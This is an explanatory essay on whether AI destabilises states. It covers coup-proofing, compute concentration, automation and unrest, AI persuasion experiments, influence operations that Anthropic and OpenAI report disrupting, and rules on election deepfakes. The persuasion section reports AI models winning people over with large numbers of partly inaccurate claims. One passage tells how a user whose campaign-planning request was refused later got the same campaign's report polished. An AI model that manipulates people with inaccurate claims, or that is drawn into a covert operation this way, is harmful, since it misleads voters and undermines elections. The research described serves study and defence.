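# Does AI destabilise states, and how does it change what governments want to control?

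## What would it mean for AI to destabilise a state?

Governments rely on tax collectors to bring in revenue, police to keep order, soldiers to deter neighbours, and most citizens to obey most of the time. Political scientists use the term *state capacity* for a government's ability to tax, police, gather information and carry out its decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to nearly all of this work because it can now draft official documents, search camera footage for a face, find weaknesses in computer networks and argue with voters. Researchers disagree about whether AI makes governments more stable or easier to bring down, and about what governments will do to acquire it or keep it from others.

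### What counts as destabilisation

AI would destabilise a state if it made the government more likely to lose the ability to rule, lose power by force, or end up at war. Most political change does not meet this definition. A protest that leads to a new law leaves the government in place, and stable states change governments through elections. A state can also lose national power without being destabilised. Britain gave up most of its empire after 1945, but its government at home did not collapse.

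Researchers who count such events need stricter rules. The United States government's Political Instability Task Force lists state failures from 1955 onwards, and *PITF* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2017) sets out the criteria for inclusion. The list covers revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and political mass murders, and "adverse regime changes". A war qualifies if each side mobilises at least 1,000 people and the fighting kills at least 1,000 in total, with more than 100 deaths in at least one year. An adverse regime change usually means a drop of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. In about a third of these cases, central authority collapsed or nearly collapsed.

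The task force leaves out wars between states, which any account of AI has to include. It also leaves out abrupt moves towards democracy, because it does not regard them as failures. But a dictator overthrown by armed crowds has still lost power by force, so "destabilise" covers that case too, whether or not the government deserved to survive. The task force does count a president's abolition of free elections as an adverse regime change, even if a referendum approves it. The president stays in office but constitutional government ends, and AI might make that easier to do.

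### The ruler's safety and the country's

*Regime security* means that a particular ruler or ruling party stays in power, while national security is the safety of the country. The textbook chapter *Regime Security* observes that in developing countries the threats to regimes come mostly from inside the country, which is where the two kinds of security begin to diverge.

They diverge most in the army, because officers who can fight a war well can also mount a coup well. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers who fear a coup therefore hold back or punish able officers, restrict training, centralise command and stop units from sharing information, even with a dangerous enemy at the border. Quinlivan, in *Coup-proofing*, instead found that regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel militaries and internal security agencies but encouraged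 expertise in the regular army. Talmadge thinks the trade-off between preventing coups and fighting well is harsher than that.

Scholars knew Saddam Hussein's Iraqi army as the model of a force weakened to prevent coups, so they were surprised that it fought quite effectively in the later years of the war with Iran (1980–88). *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) traces the improvement to a change in Saddam's view of the threats he faced, after which he altered promotions, training, command and the flow of information. By 1991 the army was ineffective again. Weakening an army to prevent coups can be rational for a ruler. The political scientist Erica De Bruin argues that a coup is much worse for a leader personally than a military defeat, according to Hamilton College's summary of her work, *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*.

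The same reasoning applies to AI. A ruler might turn down a system that would strengthen the country if it would also make a general or a company strong enough to remove the ruler. Another might buy a system that doesn't benefit the country but makes plotters easier to find.

### Four relations that AI may upset

A government has to manage its citizens, the people who carry out its orders, the companies it relies on, and other states.

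A state's relation with its citizens fails when enough of them stop obeying, perhaps because AI has taken their incomes, or because an *influence operation* (an organised and usually concealed attempt to change a population's opinions or behaviour) has turned them against the government. The relation between a ruler and the enforcers fails when soldiers and officials desert or overthrow the ruler, or when machines can do their work and a small group can seize power without them. Scholars call the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power the *winning coalition*, and a ruler with obedient machines might need a much smaller one. The relation between state and company fails when a company holds something the government cannot do without and can refuse its orders. Between states, the danger is often a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself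 to keep it after growing stronger. For example, a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless in three years may prefer to fight now.

The same technology can strengthen a government in one of these relations and weaken it in another. A government that buys a ready-made surveillance network from abroad gains power over its own citizens but becomes dependent on a supplier. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, count Myanmar's junta, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the governments interested in such systems. China exports them, and they offer buyers a shortcut to monitoring that China took decades to build. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models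 in a dispute over tax or regulation.

The United States' AI companies give it an advantage over every rival state, but it does not fully command them. Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI developer, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The technology strengthened the government against a foreign enemy while the government's control over the supplier was in doubt.

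So "does AI destabilise states?" has no single answer. The question has to specify which state, and in relation to whom.

### Who holds the technology

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few companies build. The label moves as models improve. In early December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of many tests, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

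Private money pays for most AI development. Segal reports that the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. By contrast, public funding drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. United Nations University reports that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* attributes 59 of that year's notable models to the United States and 35 to China.

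*Compute* is the stock of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems, and its ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. The five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure understates what they can use because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap. Segal gives China 15% and the United States 75%, but those figures measure the performance of chip clusters in May 2025, not ownership.

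AI developers do not always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for such estimates, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. A government that wanted to slow either company down could therefore pressure the cloud companies it rents from.

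Such pressure does not work on an *open-weight model* once it has been released. Its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw them. An international expert review concluded in February 2026 that misuse of these models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

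Open-weight models trail the frontier by a disputed margin. Raschka finds that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He compares only public releases, so the true gap could be larger if companies hold stronger models back. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates of up to nine months for Chinese models. Qian, a scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models are consistently months behind and that the binding limit is the supply of advanced chips and memory. Outside the two countries, the French company Mistral has also released the weights of its Large 4 model, according to PYMNTS's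 *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Even on the longest of these estimates, anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a capability that only a few companies hold today in less than a year.

### Concentration and control

*AI concentration* is the holding of advanced AI by few companies, agencies or states. *Government control of AI* is a government's power to see, direct, delay or forbid the development and use of an AI system, with or without owning it. People often confuse the two. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation RAND, describes a scenario in which American companies lead the field with hardly any regulation, which is concentration without control. In another scenario, the US government and chosen allies take over the computing resources, data centres and talent, which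 gives them both.

A government could also control AI without concentrating its development, by letting hundreds of developers compete while it tests every system they build and keeps the power to stop any of them. China comes fairly close. Several Chinese laboratories compete and publish their models, and Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command of its relationship with them. However, the Party does not control the copies of their models that people abroad have downloaded.

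A government can have reason to want control over AI without wanting it concentrated in a few hands, or the reverse. A ruler who fears any single powerful company may prefer that many organisations hold AI, so long as they all answer to the state. A government more worried about terrorists may accept a few private holders that it barely directs. There are many options between owning AI companies and leaving them alone. One is *soft nationalisation*, in which a government directs private AI companies through contracts, testing, licences and pressure without taking ownership.

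In 2023, Pavel and colleagues doubted that governments could control AI by controlling its inputs, because they saw data and computing power as widely available to large and small companies. Epoch AI's figures make that argument hard to maintain for frontier AI, though it may still hold for smaller models that run on modest hardware.

### What kinds of evidence exist

There is no agreed case of a government that fell because of AI, so all the evidence is indirect.

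Historical analogy can show that a mechanism has worked before. Iraq's army is evidence that fear of a coup can shape how a ruler organises force. It is weaker evidence that rulers in general behave this way, and Talmadge calls the Iraqi findings an exercise in developing a theory, so other cases have to test it. Military history also cannot settle whether AI resembles an officer corps in the relevant respects.

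A formal model is an argument written in mathematics. A theorist might describe a ruler who chooses how strong to make a security force that could either protect the ruler or take over, and then work out what each side does. The result shows what follows from the assumptions, and often which assumption the conclusion depends on, but it cannot show that real generals calculate in that way.

Experiments are the best way to establish cause. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with an AI system or read something neutral, and any later difference between the groups' opinions is then due to the conversation or to chance. But a change in survey answers is weak evidence that people will vote differently, and even weaker evidence that a government will lose control.

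The task force's case files record 131 adverse regime changes, 90 ethnic wars and 74 revolutionary wars between 1955 and 2016. Models that draw on these files, using indicators such as regime type, infant mortality and armed conflict in neighbouring countries, predict state failure two years ahead with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, according to GSDRC's *Fragility, Instability and the Failure of States*. But failure is rare, so a model that is right nine times in ten about both stable and unstable countries will still raise more false alarms than true ones. Marshall and colleagues also acknowledge that any threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", and about 15 per cent of the regime changes they examined fell close enough to the line to need individual review. The files end before the first frontier AI systems appeared.

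Newer records have a different limitation, which is that they cannot count protests that never took place. Carrozza and colleagues point out that incidents of public dissent in China, as counted by the China Dissent Monitor, have kept rising even as the state's digital surveillance has deepened. They allow that the surveillance may well be suppressing dissent that would otherwise have occurred, so the rise does not prove that it fails.

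## Could job losses from AI turn people against their governments?

The most familiar argument that AI will destabilise states is that employers will use it for tasks they used to pay people to do. People who lost money or standing as a result would blame the government, and would riot or vote for parties that promise to overturn the existing order. Marx, Keynes and Leontief all expected labour-saving machines to cause political trouble in roughly this way.

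Several things could stop job losses from AI from destabilising a state. The economy may create new jobs that are just as good as the ones machines remove. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) point out in *Political machinery* that automation took the jobs of American telephone operators and longshoremen in the twentieth century, yet most workers of that era could move into better-paid jobs. People who do end up worse off may blame their employer, foreigners or themselves. Those who blame the government may be too scattered or too discouraged to act. If they do act, the government may make concessions or send in troops, and stay in power. Voting it out is ordinary politics unless the winners dismantle constitutional government.

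### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from rural England in 1830. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Riots broke out in Kent that August, and the "Captain Swing" disturbances that followed were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties.

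In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared records of riots in 9,674 parishes with evidence of where threshing machines were used. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements, searching 60 regional papers, and through agricultural surveys of the time. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes that had a machine and 13.6% of those with no known machine.

That comparison can't show by itself that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Clay therefore made a machine less likely for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. The researchers then used only the differences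 in machine use that soil predicts, a technique called instrumental variables. It supports a causal claim if soil affected rioting only through the machines. Nobody can prove that, but parishes with more clay had not had noticeably less unrest before 1830, and they spent about as much on poor relief as the rest.

This is persuasive evidence that threshing machines increased rioting, but it is much less persuasive about by how much. The soil-based method estimates that one extra machine led to more than six extra riots in a parish between 1830 and 1832, when the average parish had 0.3. A plain regression gives an estimate below 0.4. Part of the gap is probably due to missing data on machines, which lowers the plain estimate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published an advertisement for one.

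The link between machines and riots was stronger where labourers had fewer other ways to support themselves. It was about three times as strong far from manufacturing towns as close to them, presumably because labourers near a town could leave for other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both findings rest on simple correlations, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. Voth said in an interview with the American Economic Association that there will always be something to trigger unrest, and that the question is why conditions allow it to spread.

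Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Aidt and Franck which found that the riots led to a period of institutional reform. So in the case with the strongest evidence of machine-driven unrest, the British state responded with repression and then concessions, and did not come close to collapse.

### Robots and the vote

Unlike most of the rioters of 1830, the workers who lost out to industrial robots in the 2010s could vote, and economists have looked for the effect of those losses in election results.

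Frey and colleagues studied 3,108 American counties and found that those more exposed to robots moved further towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency. They measured exposure by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs in 2011 by the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry up to 2015, then adding up the results. In the raw data, each extra robot per thousand workers went with a shift towards the Republicans that was 2.0 percentage points larger. The figure falls to 0.5 points when they control for unemployment, education, ethnicity, manufacturing and Chinese imports, and compare only counties within the same state.

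Local shocks could still have both attracted robots and changed votes. Frey and colleagues therefore recalculated exposure using each area's industries in 1980, long before the election, and got an estimate of 1.3 points. On that estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung about 0.9 points further to Trump than a county at the 25th. The average swing to the Republicans was almost 6 points, so robots would account for a modest part of it.

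Frey and colleagues' headline claim is that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260, if robot exposure had barely risen before the election. But in their calculation she wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and without it Trump still wins. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed. In a second check, using robot adoption in ten European countries, the effect runs in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful once all the controls are included. It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that robots helped Trump, but not that they won him the election. Places with a lot of car factories in 1980 may also have moved to the right for other reasons, and no reworking of the county figures can rule that out.

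County data also cannot show whether the people who lost out from automation were the ones who changed their votes, because the same town can have both winners and losers. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore measures each person's exposure to automation. It estimates which occupations each person would likely have held before automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. It then combines these estimates with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots.

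The 2021 paper covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. More exposed people were more supportive of the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalisation and fear of losing status. The paper's measure of exposure is closer to the individual voter than the American study's, but it is still a prediction about each person, not an observed job loss.

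*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the most direct evidence on whether people blame their government. To isolate the effect of robots, it uses the pace of robot adoption in other countries, which a country's own politics is unlikely to affect. People more exposed to robots thought worse of the economy and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. They also felt less able to influence politics, which could discourage some of them from voting.

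Voters can react to job losses from automation without blaming the technology. Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign and promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, 35% named technology as a reason and 32% named jobs moving abroad. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that economic distress pushed voters to the right partly because trade unions had declined, and the researchers describe automation as one of several processes behind the realignment of European politics. A government could therefore lose support over AI even if hardly any voters mention it, and they could direct their anger at immigrants or trade before technology companies.

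### Young workers in 2026

The argument begins with AI displacing workers, which has not happened on a large scale so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

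By contrast, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There is no such gap for experienced workers. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the decline is concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

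Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argued in response to an earlier version of the paper that blaming AI was a flawed diagnosis. Higher interest rates are one rival explanation, although the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. Remote work is another, because it makes junior staff more expensive to train, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes.

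Other data on AI and jobs are mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible link between AI and total employment, but British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% were underemployed, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But employers who had planned in the autumn to hire slightly fewer people from the class of 2026 by spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

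The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not a cause of the weak job market. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young people, but it doesn't explain why employment fell in the exposed occupations and grew in the others.

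A study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs seems to contradict the Stanford result. It covered more than 21,000 American firms, and those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But firms that can afford a lot of AI were probably growing anyway, so the figure is weak evidence of how AI affected their hiring. The evidence so far suggests that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind and that AI is a plausible contributor, but how much it has contributed is unknown.

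Even if AI explains the whole gap, reduced hiring is unlikely to trigger a revolt. When a company never advertises a job, nobody is dismissed, and the people who might have got it don't know one another. A factory closure, by contrast, gives hundreds of people in one town the same grievance on the same day.

Politicians could also draw on public unease about AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a 2025 survey of 47 countries by University of Melbourne researchers, in which only 35% of American respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 69% in China and 74% in Nigeria. The question was about AI in general, and people can distrust a technology without being angry at their government. But in a 2017 Pew poll that Frey and colleagues cite, well before chatbots became popular, 58% of Americans already wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could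 give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

### Whether AI would follow the old pattern

The historical record is the strongest objection to this argument. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 14%, even though people worked longer hours. Workers petitioned Parliament, smashed looms and burned barns. The state survived several decades of this unrest, and real wages then more than doubled by 1900. Two centuries later, the adoption of robots shifted some votes to the right, but the countries affected continued to hold elections.

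The historical record is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out upheavals that automation might have caused if rulers had allowed it. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labour-saving inventions for fear of unrest, as Frey and colleagues point out. Britain's government was the first to consistently support mechanisation, and Britain may have been unusually able to bear the risk of unrest.

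Those who expect worse from AI say that it will move faster and reach educated workers. Speed did matter in 1830. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing machines wiped out most winter earnings for the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no skilled jobs in return, whereas later waves of automation were gradual and hit smaller groups, such as telephone operators. In mid-2026, AI still looks more like those later waves. It has not reduced the employment of experienced workers, and young people can still turn to less exposed occupations, where their numbers are growing. AI would resemble threshing machines much more closely if employers began to dismiss experienced staff across many kinds of office work at once, because a displaced accountant could not then retrain as a paralegal. The three economists NPR interviewed disagree about how much AI is affecting jobs today,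 but all expect a major shift in employment.

Robots mainly hurt men without degrees, and the electoral studies captured those men's politics. Generative AI affects graduates more and, on average, affects women more than men. Nobody has shown that these groups would respond to losing their careers by supporting the radical right or any other particular party. They may be better placed to organise, but they may also have more savings and more to lose from disorder.

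Firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so a state could tax the wealth they produce and pass it on to the people who lost out, Colantone told Bocconi University. Governments lacked this advantage when imports closed factories. But a government must be able and willing to tax those firms, and it would have less reason to do so if it came to depend less on ordinary workers for its revenue.

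## Does AI-driven influence weaken governments, and what have they done to limit it?

Influence operations try to create grievances or to turn existing ones, such as those of people who lose work to AI, against a chosen target. The fear that AI will weaken governments in this way combines the claims that AI can change people's minds, that it makes influence operations cheaper, and that such operations have changed political outcomes. The first claim could be true without the others. A persuasive chatbot has no effect unless people are willing to talk to it, and a cheap operation may reach nobody.

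### What a conversation can do to an opinion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

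The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they fell about four points short of it.

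The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

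Earlier experiments had already found a conflict between persuasion and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 issues. Around 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

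In the 2025 paper, training a small open-weight model to pick its most persuasive replies also raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model. A government therefore cannot rely on the big AI companies to keep persuasive systems away from its opponents.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 paper, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An effect of two points could still decide a close election if a campaign could produce it across the electorate, but the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation. They also heard only one side, whereas in an election the other party can use the same models.

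Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on petition-signing. But the size of an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action. No experiment of this kind has tested whether an AI can get someone to join a riot or refuse an order.

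### More output, few readers

AI developers can see some influence operations while the operators are still writing the material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The company changed its politics to suit each client. In another case, one employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write screen captions, voiceover scripts and headlines for broadcast. These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few people produce as much as a newsroom once did.

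Evidence that these operations reached real people is much harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from one to six, with one meaning that activity stays on a single platform and among the operation's own accounts. Anthropic put the 70-site network in category two because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own accounts. Most of the influence content Anthropic discovered drew little or no genuine engagement.

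According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. AI wrote both, so the difference almost certainly came from the audience each account already had.

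Operations reached more people when they got into established media. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded, and the station broadcast it daily. Anthropic rated that operation category four. OpenAI gave a low category four to an operation that placed articles by a probably non-existent scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin", on African news sites. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that a fake think tank with an invented index of national sovereignty generally got few views on its social media posts.

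These reports probably miss the most capable operators, because the companies see only what people do with their own models and catch only some of the misuse. An account linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's documents described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines, where no American company could monitor their use or cut off access. OpenAI could match some of these claims to real activity online, but much of the account rests on what officials told their superiors.

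AI-driven influence operations often benefit governments. The Central African operation supported the country's president as well as Russia. The 70-site network mostly supported the Congolese government in its dispute with Rwanda. Anthropic also found a Turkish company selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts and voter data for all 222 constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not say that he or his office asked for them. Cheap propaganda is useful to anyone who can pay, and incumbents usually have more money and better access to radio and television than challengers.

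### Elections since 2024

American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet transformed them. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compares influence data from 2016 and 2024 and finds a shift from repeating the same message in bulk to more varied and targeted text. One would expect this shift if operators had begun to use AI, but the study does not show that AI caused it, and it does not measure votes.

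Moldova held a parliamentary election in September 2025 after a long Russian campaign against its pro-European president, Maia Sandu. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to write articles and had spread fabricated claims about Sandu. The one post that exactly matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority. It might have won by more without the Russian campaign, but the election is not evidence that AI can bring down a government.

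In the United States, the heaviest users of political AI were the parties. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI before the November 2026 midterm elections. Spending on them came to more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a Republican ad that used a *deepfake*, a realistic fabrication of a real person's image or voice, to show the Texas Democrat James Talarico reciting his old social media posts to a camera. He had written the posts but never filmed the video. The spending shows that campaigns expected the ads to work, but not that the ads changed any result.

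### Romania's annulled vote

Romania is the case people most often cite as proof that AI can overturn an election. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in breach of electoral law.

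Two days earlier the president had declassified intelligence reports. They alleged that some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, that organisers had paid influencers to promote Georgescu without marking the videos as political advertising, and that the methods resembled Russian ones. They also described more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign.

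The reports gave good grounds to think that somebody had paid for a hidden campaign, but they did not prove that Russia had directed it and could not show how many votes it had won. It became less clear who was responsible when the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. Prosecutors later described a Russian campaign in more detail and indicted Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies.

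AI played a small part, judging by the public evidence. The declassified reports describe coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning but long predates chatbots. They do not describe a persuasive AI talking to voters or a deepfake that swung the result. Later debate has given the court's mention of artificial intelligence more weight than the evidence supports.

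The annulment was itself a serious shock to the state. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Romania barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. Constitutional government survived, but millions of Romanians had seen a court discard their votes. An influence operation can do a lot of damage by provoking an annulment, even if it persuades hardly anyone.

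### Labels and platform duties

China has one of the broadest labelling rules. Since September 2025, AI services must put a visible or audible label on many kinds of synthetic content and embed a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to be synthetic. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, before the labelling duty began, it reported removing more than 960,000 items and acting against some 3,500 AI products. Those figures measure the regulator's activity, not whether fewer people were deceived, and many of the items broke China's general content rules.

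The European Union splits the task between two laws. Its AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated output in machine-readable form and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties began to apply in August 2026, mainly under national regulators, who have had little time to enforce them. The Digital Services Act covers distribution. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian election in December 2024. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because the site's paid verification badges misled users about who was behind an account. The X case did not involve AI, but most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI describe rely on fake identities.

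Labelling AI-written messages may inform readers without protecting them from influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. A label could still help a journalist or an investigator trace a forgery, but it does little against an operator who runs an open-weight model and leaves the label out.

### Bans on election deepfakes

South Korea went further by banning campaign deepfakes. Since January 2024, making or spreading them in the 90 days before an election has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison. The National Election Commission finds the material and orders its removal. It recorded 388 violations around the 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 around the 2025 presidential election. The rise could mean that the ban fails to deter people, the tools have become easier to use, or the commission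 has become better at finding deepfakes. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the law.

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising. More than half the states have passed their own laws, which mostly require a disclaimer or prohibit deceptive deepfakes close to an election, and leave enforcement to state officials or to lawsuits by the candidates depicted. Plaintiffs including X and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged California's two main laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the one that required platforms to remove deceptive election content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. He struck down the other, which restricted the people who distribute such content, as a violation of free speech.

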